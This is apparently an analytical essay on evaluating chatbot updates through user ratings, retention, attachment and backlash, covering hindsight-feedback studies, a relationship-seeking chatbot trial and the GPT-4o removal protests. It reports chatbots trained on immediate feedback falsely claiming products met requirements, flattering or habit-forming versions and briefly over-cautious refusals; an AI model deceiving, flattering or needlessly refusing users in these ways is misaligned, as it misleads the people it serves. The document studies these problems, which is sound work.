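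An immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects from the product, and the chatbot can raise her expectations by exaggerating. A hindsight rating depends more on a simulated outcome, which the chatbot's claims cannot change, so exaggerating raises the rating much less. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, provided that its errors do not depend on what the chatbot said. In their simulations, training on immediate feedback raised shoppers' satisfaction while the real value of their choices fell. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the options had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none met the requirement.

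The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers scored each decision 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

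| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on the first rating would have found almost no difference between the chatbots, or narrowly favored the one whose advice people later regretted. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings had generally made better decisions, but the researchers found no significant relation between ratings and decision quality for the other chatbot. Similar people had done the same task and answered the same question, so the difference apparently arose because the other chatbot had learned to satisfy people without giving good advice.

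Hindsight works well for shopping because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and participants found out within minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may wait years for the outcome and never learn how the alternative would have gone. A simulator would have to invent both futures, so its assumptions about marriage would shape the advice. The human study also gave no further information to people who bought nothing, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never have found out. Ratings collected this way can therefore miss the harm done by too much caution.

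A developer can instead ask people what they would like to want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built recommendation systems that adjusted in real time to either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, those who got recommendations based on their ideals clicked somewhat less, but they felt better off, were more likely to consider their time well spent, and were willing to pay more for the service. A company that chose between the two systems by counting clicks would have rejected the one people valued more.

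Stated ideals can also mislead, because people may name the tastes they think they ought to have. The willingness to pay is some reassurance, but people can feel better off without being so, and choosing among recommendations is much simpler than receiving advice. A user could tell a chatbot that she wants frank criticism because frankness sounds admirable, then find that the criticism stops her from writing.

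*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) takes a third approach, which doesn't require asking people questions. It proposes that developers observe behavior over a longer period and use it to tune algorithms away from what people want and towards what people think they should do. It also suggests comparing new users with experienced ones to separate habit from learning. Longer observation helps when people correct their own mistakes, as many do after a purchase they regret. It helps less when the same impulse recurs every day, because a year of impulsive visits looks much like a year of visits that people were satisfied with.

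### Return visits as a reason to release a version

Retention can reflect momentary preferences, even though people have often had a chance to see what a chatbot's advice was worth before they come back. People decide quickly whether to return, often before they have reconsidered anything. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more willing to return after a single conversation.

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 decides whether to visit, so a return visit shows that the user expects some benefit. It doesn't show which version is better, because she would come back to both the plain version in the first table, which is worth 2.25 a visit, and the flattering one, which is worth 1.

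Return visits become misleading when impulse also affects the decision to visit. Suppose a user needs a chatbot on 30% of days and always opens it on those days. On other days, she opens the plain version 10% of the time and the flattering one 40% of the time. A visit she needs benefits her by 2 units, and a visit she doesn't need harms her by 1 unit.

| Version | Days visited per week | Total value, judged at the end of the week |
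|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Flattering | 4.1 | 2.2 |

In an example with invented numbers, a user returns to the flattering version of an AI over 50% more often but ends up about 40% worse off. The mechanism is plausible: in a four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, for example, people's wish for future AI companionship grew even as their enjoyment declined.

Choosing chatbot versions by retention can favor habit over usefulness. Suppose each candidate update changes the return rate in two independent ways, by making the chatbot more or less useful and by making it more or less habit-forming. Both effects are normally distributed around zero. If the company releases only the updates that raise the return rate, the average gain from each effect will be proportional to its variance. If the habit effect is typically twice as large as the usefulness effect, its variance is four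 times as large, so habit contributes four times as much to the rise in returns. This is a concern if usefulness is harder to improve than habit-forming appeal, which is likely for a chatbot that already answers most questions well.

According to the New York Times, OpenAI had figures on return visits for its flattering update of April 2025 but none for its staff's unease. It later promised to let behavioral problems block a release, which amounts to a decision not to accept such problems in exchange for more return visits. This rule protects users only from problems the company has thought to test for, and OpenAI can still use retention to choose which of the passing versions to release.

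A company could keep retention as a release criterion but also check why users return. It could ask a random sample of returning users whether they are glad they came back, and ask people who left why they did. It could also check whether the extra visits come from people with new tasks or from people reopening the same conversation for reassurance. If a version increases return visits but users are glad of a smaller share of them, the increase is a reason to hold that version back.

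### When the first reaction is right

People can judge a reply well immediately when they can already see what matters. If a programmer runs the code a chatbot gave her and it crashes, her thumbs-down a few seconds later is as good as any judgement she could make next week. The same is true when a reply ignores half of her question, misstates a fact about her own job or insults her. Waiting would only give her time to forget details, and other users would run into the same fault in the meantime.

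Many complaints about refusals are sound. Someone who asks how to "kill" a frozen program and gets a warning about violence knows that the chatbot has misunderstood her. In other cases a refusal protects a third person, such as a former partner whose address the user wants. The user's anger may accurately reflect her own interests, and it would probably be just as strong a week later. But her rating leaves out the other person's side, and asking her later would not change that.

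Later judgement can also be biased. In experiments by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988), people rated the same medical decision as worse when they learned that it had turned out badly, although the doctor could not have known the result. Similarly, a user who follows sound advice but has bad luck may blame the chatbot. Training on such judgements would teach a chatbot to avoid blame, for instance by hedging or recommending whatever is conventional. A developer can average out ordinary luck over many users, but a few vivid disasters may still have too much influence.

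People also have reasons to defend what they did. Someone who ended a marriage on a chatbot's advice has a strong motive to believe the advice was good, and the believers in the Claude conversations approved of replies that had led some of them to lose money and relationships. In such cases, people may rate a reply less honestly later than they would have early on.

Finally, a later survey may miss people who disliked the new version enough to leave. Suppose 1,000 people use it, 300 regret it and leave, and the company surveys the 700 who remain. If 630 of them approve, the survey gives an approval rate of 90%, but only 63% of those who tried the version approve of it. To avoid this error, the company has to select the people it will survey before they start using the version, and then contact them whether or not they stay.

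## Attachment to a system and protest at its loss

People can want to keep something they no longer enjoy much. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge separated them to explain addiction, in which a person may pursue a drug harder while enjoying it less.

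How much a user likes a chatbot shows in how pleasant she finds talking to it, and how much she wants it shows in whether she misses it afterwards and how much trouble she would take to keep it. She is attached to a system when she wants that system in particular, so that losing it would distress her even if she could have another. Attachment is not a fault in itself, since people are attached to friends and homes in much the same way. But a user who protests at losing a system is expressing wanting, and the developer cannot tell from the protest alone whether she still enjoyed the system or gained anything from it.

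### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

The best evidence that liking and wanting can separate in chatbot users comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in December 2025. They ran two trials with a total of 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

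Everyone talked to the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how strongly it behaved as if it wanted a relationship. They did this by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers derived from about 16,000 pairs of contrasting responses, to the model's internal activations as it processed text. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values made the model joke, talk about its supposed feelings and show interest in the user as a friend. Negative values made it formal and impersonal, and zero left it unchanged. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of these five versions, to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, and to use a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

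The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. Each figure is a difference in average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
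| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the others by 11 points in the first session, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. Over time, they found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the others more engaging by about the same amount. A developer who compared the versions only on the first day would have seen an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that lasted.

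Wanting, by contrast, rose. Participants' sadness when the week's conversations ended increased by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so part of it may reflect a larger loss rather than stronger attachment. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in good human relationships too, but that attachment in those relationships deepens as they bring benefits.

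The researchers then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a sign of developing dependency. The 23.0% covers all five versions, including the coldest. The relationship-seeking versions raised the share by only about 4 percentage points compared with the relationship-avoiding ones, or one extra person in 23. The share was about 9 points higher among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version than among people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The main classification uses only the direction of change, so it puts someone whose enjoyment slipped slightly in the same group as someone who felt hooked.

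### Dose and wellbeing

More warmth did not always produce more attachment. Kirk and colleagues drew dose-response curves, which plot an effect against the strength of its cause. If λ is the multiplier on the steering vector, each curve has the form

effect = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

For both liking and attachment, b was positive while c and d were negative. The effect therefore rises with λ at first, then falls once the negative terms outweigh the positive one. Of the five doses, 0.5 produced the most engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship. With so few doses, the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

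A developer who adds warmth until users stop responding well would therefore stop near the dose that creates the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues also used a language model to score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025. They estimated that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at a dose of 0.28, so a typical developer who followed engagement would still have reason to add more warmth. In separate tests, sycophancy rose steadily with the dose, so the trial cannot show what warmth would do without sycophancy.

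The extra attachment brought no measurable gain in health. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Emotional health did not differ between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). An average difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is therefore unlikely for either measure. People felt slightly happier right after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but that effect also shrank over the month.

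Random assignment makes these results good evidence of how warm chatbots compare with cold ones, but not of whether a month with a chatbot is better than a month without one. To explore that, the researchers compared the month-long trial with the single-session trial. Participants who discussed politics for a month ended with better emotional health than those who had a single session, while participants who discussed emotional topics for a month ended about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, and those who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for one.

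At the end, participants could finish at once or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but this too is a comparison between the trials, so it has the same problem. Within the four-week trial, the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly on average between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

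### Replika's users in 2023

In February 2023 Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, removed erotic role-play. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarizes a case study in which users equated the removal with their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. The next month, the company restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February.

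Another companion app, Soulmate, shut down later that year. The communication researcher Jaime Banks found that its users described the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. Some thought of their companion as a personality they could move, and tried to recreate it on another service. Others thought their companion existed only in that app, and mourned it.

Grief of this kind shows how much people wanted the companion, but not whether it was good for them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites interviews with 18 Replika users, which found that the relationship could be rewarding and improve people's sense of wellbeing. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common this was.

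### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users the same day. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. At the launch event, OpenAI had it write its own eulogy. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit forum filling with complaints almost at once. Some had lost a way of working, and others felt bereaved. On 10 August, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies, and that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people relied on for their work.

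When GPT-4o returned, only paying users could choose it, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their 'romantic' companion*. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that a subset of its paying users had asked for more time to move their projects and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It said this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality, gave more help with creative work and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026 it announced that these improvements were in place, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it would retire the model on 13 February. By then several wrongful-death lawsuits named GPT-4o. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small,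 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model.

After the retirement, business, enterprise and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still build it into their own software. GPT-5.1 was one of the models meant to make up for the loss, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

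### What the protesters objected to

Lai studied the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by only 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and coded it for ten features. About 13% of posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work, including some from people who had built a creative business around its responses. About 27% expressed relational attachment, and 6% expressed both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." More than half of the posts had none of the ten features.

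Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned these private grievances into a collective protest. Using word lists, Lai found that 27.7% of posts about losing choice also made claims about rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of other posts. In the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Language of grief and betrayal showed no similar link to loss of choice.

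The explanation is plausible, but it rests on associations between words in the same posts. Someone who writes that a company forced a change on her is already close to complaining about her rights. But if Lai is right, part of the protest did not depend on whether GPT-4o was the better model. A user could agree on reflection that GPT-5 served her better and still object that OpenAI had switched her without asking.

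The protest also went on for months. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement in February. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the posts and found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o in 22,879 of them. The table gives the share of those posts in each main category, and a post could fall into two.

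| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

Wu's checks on the coding are still preliminary. For the coding of people's reasons, they cover 200 posts and one human coder, and agreement was moderate to good for the main categories. The sample also includes only people committed enough to use the hashtag, and the average account posted about ten times. The figures therefore describe an active movement, and we cannot infer from them what most former users of GPT-4o thought.

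### How a protest can exceed the loss

The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports a skeptical reading of the protest. If a month of short conversations can make people sadder at parting while their enjoyment fades and their health stays the same, a year of use could leave them desperate to keep something that no longer benefits them much. Their protest would be sincere, but they might disown the want behind it if they saw how little they gained.

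People also tend to give more weight to losses than to equal gains, which is called loss aversion. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some people a mug and asked what price they would accept for it. The owners typically wanted about $7. Other people, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at about $3, even though both groups would end up with either a mug or cash.

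The same tendency could inflate a protest about a chatbot. Suppose a new version improves some things by 3 units in a user's own estimation and worsens others by 2, for a net gain of 1. If she counts losses double, the change feels like 3 − (2 × 2) = −1, and she protests. If she had started with the new version and the company moved her to the old one, the change would feel like 2 − (2 × 3) = −4, and she would also protest. Since she would protest either change, her protest is poor evidence about which version is better.

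Some protesters may also have been mistaken about what they had lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy by scoring 2,100 responses from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini to 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. It found no statistically significant difference in empathy. The researchers interpret the protest as grief caused by attachment, not a rational assessment of lost ability. However, they tested GPT-5-mini rather than the larger related model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. People may also have missed GPT-4o's humor or creativity, which an empathy score would not capture.

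Giving in to users' attachment can keep a faulty system in use. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study that found a high level of attachment in Japanese posts, warns that companies may keep older models with known safety problems to avoid a backlash. If the old model flatters people or handles a crisis badly, each extra month in use exposes its users to more harm, including those who never asked to keep it.

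### Valuing a particular thing

Reluctance to give something up can be reasonable. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something somewhat better could replace them. He thought that someone who values a thing wants that particular thing to continue, not just the amount of value it has. He also described personal valuing, in which a thing matters to someone because of its place in her life, as with an old eraser he would not have exchanged for a new one. He accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh this bias towards existing things, and he saw no reason to conserve injustice.

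On this view, a user could know that GPT-5 makes fewer mistakes, know how OpenAI trained GPT-4o to please her, and still want the model she wrote her first novel with. Her preference would be reflective, and showing that the new model was just as empathetic would not address it. Exact replacement may also be impossible. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports an OpenAI developer's explanation that a model's personality shifts with random factors in each training run, so the company could not recreate GPT-4o's character if it tried.

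Loss aversion and Cohen's view both predict that people will refuse to switch in either direction, so the refusal is not evidence for one over the other. Length of use might help distinguish them, because the mug experiment produced its effect within minutes, whereas valuing something for its place in one's life normally takes a shared history. If people who had used GPT-4o for a week resisted its loss as strongly as people who had used it for a year, loss aversion would be the more likely explanation. A researcher could also explain loss aversion to users and see whether they still stood by their choice.

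It is less clear what users of GPT-4o were attached to. OpenAI had updated the model's personality repeatedly, so the Rui of August 2025 did not behave quite like the Rui of a year before. A defender can answer that friends change too. A more serious problem is that the attachment may depend on false beliefs. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, even participants whose model had no memory of them perceived the relationship-seeking versions as considerably more personalized. A month with these versions also made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. If correcting such beliefs would end the attachment, it is not a reflective value. But personal valuing does not require such beliefs, since Cohen valued his eraser without thinking that it remembered him.

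Some users also report benefits that lasted. Duchesne and Xu (2025), in *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, analyzed responses from 645 people recruited in December 2025 through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Current users with a disability or health condition rated their wellbeing and functioning an average of 4.1 points higher on a ten-point scale during stable access to GPT-4o than before it. Their average rating fell by about as much after August 2025. In a February 2026 follow-up survey of 110 users with such conditions, 82% said the benefits had grown over time.

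The sampling makes these figures a poor guide to GPT-4o's users in general. People who had happily moved on would rarely have seen the survey, and both authors belong to the movement and use GPT-4o. Respondents rated their lives before, during and after stable access all at once, from memory, in the middle of a campaign. Duchesne and Xu compare the benefit with that of antidepressants, but they had no control group. Both rounds ended before the final retirement, so they do not show how people fared once GPT-4o had left ChatGPT.

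The survey and the trial are compatible. Kirk and colleagues measured average effects on people from the general population, who held short conversations as part of a study. A small group of users, especially autistic people or those with few others to talk to, could have gained a great deal without changing that average. The survey gives reason to look for such a group but cannot show how large it is or how much it gained.

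### What the return and retirement show about reflective values

Within three days, OpenAI decided to bring GPT-4o back, before anyone could know how they would feel about GPT-5 after a month. The company would almost certainly have made the same decision even if most protesters would have been content by September, so the decision did not depend on their considered values. It was still defensible because it restored an option without forcing it on anyone and gave people time to compare the models.

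Making later models warmer is harder to defend on the same grounds. GPT-5.1 was warmer by default for everyone, including people who had never been attached to GPT-4o. If moderate warmth creates the most attachment, one group's attachment may have led OpenAI to make a system that causes more attachment in other people. The new warmth controls reduce this concern, but many people never change default settings.

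OpenAI's figure of 0.1% may overstate how far the protest faded. The company did not say how many people that was, but 0.1% of the 700 million who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025 would be 700,000. The percentage is also based on all users, including those who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Some people with access may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because ChatGPT kept moving their conversations to another model. In the survey by Duchesne and Xu, 97% of 129 people who had left ChatGPT gave this switching as a reason. Others may have used GPT-4o only once a week, or started moving their work because they expected to lose it again.

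Low use is still some evidence that people changed their minds. Many of the original protesters were paying customers who could have kept choosing GPT-4o, and some probably tried the newer models and missed the old one less than they had expected. OpenAI could have checked this by following a random sample of people who were using GPT-4o in early August 2025, recording which model they chose six months later, and asking those who had switched why, but it has published no such study.

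Even a perfect count would not settle what OpenAI owed the people who still used GPT-4o. If all of them had thought carefully and still wanted it, they would have been just as small a share of users, and OpenAI would have had the same reason to retire it, which was to concentrate on the models most people use. The retirement may have suited the majority, but the decision did not depend on whether the minority's attachment was reflective.

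Some members of that minority have worked hard to keep GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on attempts to recreate the model shortly before its retirement. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report from October, found the campaign still active eight months later. One campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, so that people could run GPT-4o without the company having to maintain it. These people still want GPT-4o back after months without it in ChatGPT, which counts against dismissing their wish as a passing reaction. But people who stopped wanting it back have little reason to post about it, so no one knows how many of the original protesters still feel this way.

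## Outrage and the signs of a considered norm

People who protest a change to an AI system read one another's posts, which affects what they write next. The size and tone of a backlash therefore depend on how anger spreads as well as on how many people object and how strongly. To tell whether a protest expresses a considered norm, a developer has to separate the spread of anger from the underlying objections.

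### How a backlash grows

Moral outrage is anger, disgust or contempt at something a person sees as a moral violation, together with a wish to blame or punish someone for it. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares teach people to express it. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labeled tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. A doubling of the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets predicted 2% to 3% more outrage from that user on the next day of tweeting, after the researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much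 feedback their other tweets received. The effect is small for one person on one day, but it can add up across a large network.

Two experiments with 120 participants each provided better causal evidence. In one, participants scrolled through a simulated feed in which either three quarters of the tweets or none expressed outrage. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and had an incentive to collect likes. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them increasingly often. Those who had seen the outraged feed also favored outraged tweets in the first round, before they had received any likes. People therefore learned from what others were doing as well as from rewards. Brady and colleagues measured only what people expressed, so someone who posts furiously about a chatbot may be only mildly annoyed.

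Readers of political tweets tend to overestimate how outraged the writers felt. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, messaged people within 15 minutes of a political tweet and asked how outraged they had felt when writing it. Other people then read the tweets and estimated the writers' outrage. The first study had 133 writers and 110 readers, and the second had 200 writers and 190 readers. In the third, 350 new readers rated the tweets from the second. On a seven-point scale, readers overestimated outrage by about 0.6 points in all three studies but did not overestimate happiness. The researchers could not fully determine whether readers had misread the tweets or writers had exaggerated their feelings.

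In another experiment, 600 people saw one of two feeds. The writers in both feeds had reported the same level of outrage, but one feed contained tweets whose outrage readers tended to overestimate. People who saw that feed rated the whole network's outrage at 5.82, compared with 3.53 for the other feed. Readers who had rated the overestimated tweets one at a time gave them an average of only 5.30, so people who saw the whole feed probably gave extra weight to the angriest posts. In an experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the overestimated feed also considered outraged posts more acceptable in that network. Overestimating other people's anger can therefore encourage people to express more anger themselves.

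These studies concern American politics on Twitter, so their figures may not hold for complaints about chatbots. But an employee who reads an angry forum about a chatbot has the same limited cues, and may also give the angriest posts too much weight. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* raises the possibility that a small group condemning someone can draw in onlookers until the punishment is greater than would be best.

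Anger usually spreads only after something happens. In *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) found that offline events drove every major shift in hostility on American political Twitter during the 2020 election year, and that the most hostile and like-minded networks magnified those events. A sudden backlash is therefore a good reason to look for a change in the AI system, but its size is a poor measure of how bad the change was.

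### Availability cascades and technology panics

People judge how common or dangerous something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, use this tendency to explain how public alarm can reinforce itself. In an availability cascade, someone expresses a belief and others repeat it, and the belief seems more plausible as people come across it more often. In their account, some people repeat the belief because they infer from others' apparent beliefs that it is true, and some misstate their own views to remain socially acceptable. Activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, may try to start a cascade that advances their aims.

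A large protest can have little evidence behind it. Suppose an update is equally likely to have made a chatbot worse or not, and each user's own impression is right 70% of the time. Users post in turn and can read earlier posts. The first two report, from their own impressions, that the chatbot is worse. The third has the opposite impression, but when she combines it with the two posts, the odds that the chatbot is worse are (0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7), or 7 to 3, so she complains too. She would have complained whatever her own impression, so the fourth user learns nothing from her post. He and everyone after him reason the same way and also complain.

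A thousand such posts contain only as much evidence as the first two, which makes it about 84% likely that the chatbot is worse. If five users had all reached that view independently, it would be about 99% likely. A developer can collect more independent impressions by privately asking a random sample of users about an update before they read others' opinions.

Alarm can also depend more on a technology's novelty than on its effects. In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". A technology becomes popular, people worry about its effects on the young, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, and before they finish, people are worrying about a newer technology. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes Orben's warning that psychologists help keep the cycle going.

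Many older worries about technology now look quaint. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* recalls Socrates' complaint that writing would make learners forgetful, and reports that personal experience with a technology reduces people's belief that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* describes how privacy panics over technologies from portable cameras to drones subsided, and suggests that some current concerns about AI may subside too.

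A concern that fades was not necessarily mistaken. People may learn from experience that a technology is harmless, or they may get used to the harm. An objection can also fade because it succeeded, and in this way a panic can contribute to a considered norm. Worry about portable cameras and intrusive newspapers led Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to publish "The Right to Privacy" in 1890, and the article helped establish privacy as a legal right in the United States.

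### Seven signs of a considered norm

Researchers can examine a backlash for signs that people share a standard, would uphold it on reflection and can defend it with reasons, but any of these signs can be misleading.

An objection that people have thought through should persist after attention moves elsewhere. A developer could test this by surveying a random sample of users in the first week and the same people again after one, three and six months. Counting posts is less reliable because a few people can post many times. If 1,000 people each post once in August and 100 of them each post ten times in February, the number of posts is the same, but 90% of the protesters have stopped. People may also stop objecting because they have become used to a behavior or have left the service, and a small group may keep objecting because its members reward one another's anger.

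A shared standard should have support from more than one group. The same survey could compare objections among light and heavy users, people in different countries and supporters of different parties. The lowest group's objection rate is as informative as the average, because a high average can hide a group in which almost nobody objects. However, broad agreement can come from a cascade, and a serious fault can affect very few people. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice only to people with eating disorders, most users will never encounter the problem.

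People also need accurate knowledge of what the system did. A researcher can ask protesters to describe the behavior, check their descriptions against conversations and controlled tests, then show them the results and ask whether they still object. Kuran and Sunstein proposed an easily accessible scientific database to reduce people's dependence on popular misperceptions of risk. A developer could similarly publish its tests and examples, because otherwise protesters may seem ignorant only because the company has withheld the facts. Users can also be right about a behavior and wrong about its cause, like those who noticed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 and assumed that OpenAI had intended it.

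Someone with a principled objection should apply it to similar cases. If she objects to flattery because it misleads people, she should also object when a rival company's chatbot flatters them. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to cases that differ only in details the stated reason makes irrelevant, then comparing their verdicts. This method favors people who are good at stating principles. Someone who, like Huck Finn, cannot state a reason may be responding to a morally important difference that the researchers have overlooked.

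A backlash is more likely to reflect a considered norm if it applies a commitment that people had already made, such as a law, a professional code or a developer's behavior specification. Researchers should look for the commitment in documents or surveys from before the backlash, because angry people can usually find a principle to fit their case afterwards. A vague commitment, such as one to freedom, may support both sides. Commitments can also be wrong, and a new kind of behavior may require a new norm.

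An objection that reflects a considered norm should stay the same when the company or the politics changes. A researcher could show people the same conversation under different company names, or the same refusal applied to politicians from different parties. If 60% object under one company's name and 35% under another's, the name accounts for a difference of 25 percentage points.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) shows why this check is useful. The researchers used language models to classify the sentiment and topics of 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots. After the release of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, the share of positive posts rose by 4.2 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 8.0. Posters repeatedly discussed Musk, partly as a political figure. It can still be reasonable to consider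 who made a system, for example when people judge a company more harshly because it has broken the same promise before.

Finally, people who hold a norm should be willing to give something up for it. Posting takes almost no effort and can win approval. *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) analyzed nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions. Outraged posts received more likes and reposts, but outrage did not predict how many people signed. Outrage was indirectly associated with more signatures, through wider circulation, but with fewer at a given level of circulation.

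Signing takes little effort, so a developer could instead ask people whether they would give up a feature or switch services to avoid a behavior, then offer them the choice and see what they do. What people are willing to sacrifice shows how much they want something, but not whether they endorse wanting it. The same monthly fee is also a much greater sacrifice for some users than for others.

### Three backlashes compared

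The table applies these signs to the sycophancy complaints of April 2025, the protest over GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 and the protest over its retirement in February 2026. The February protest continued the August one, so it helps in judging persistence but is not an independent case. It also concerned more than access to a model. Wu found that about 8% of the interpretable posts between August 2025 and March 2026 were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and other interventions that changed the model's behavior. "Missing" means the evidence described here does not measure the sign.

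| Sign | Sycophancy, April 2025 | Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Retirement of GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Missing; OpenAI withdrew the update within days | Partial; the campaign lasted, but how many of the first protesters stayed is unknown | Partial; a committed group was still active in October |
| Breadth | Missing; many users complained, but test users had liked the model | Partial; complaints covered work, attachment and choice, but came from self-selected posters | Partial; the campaign was multilingual, but no random survey exists |
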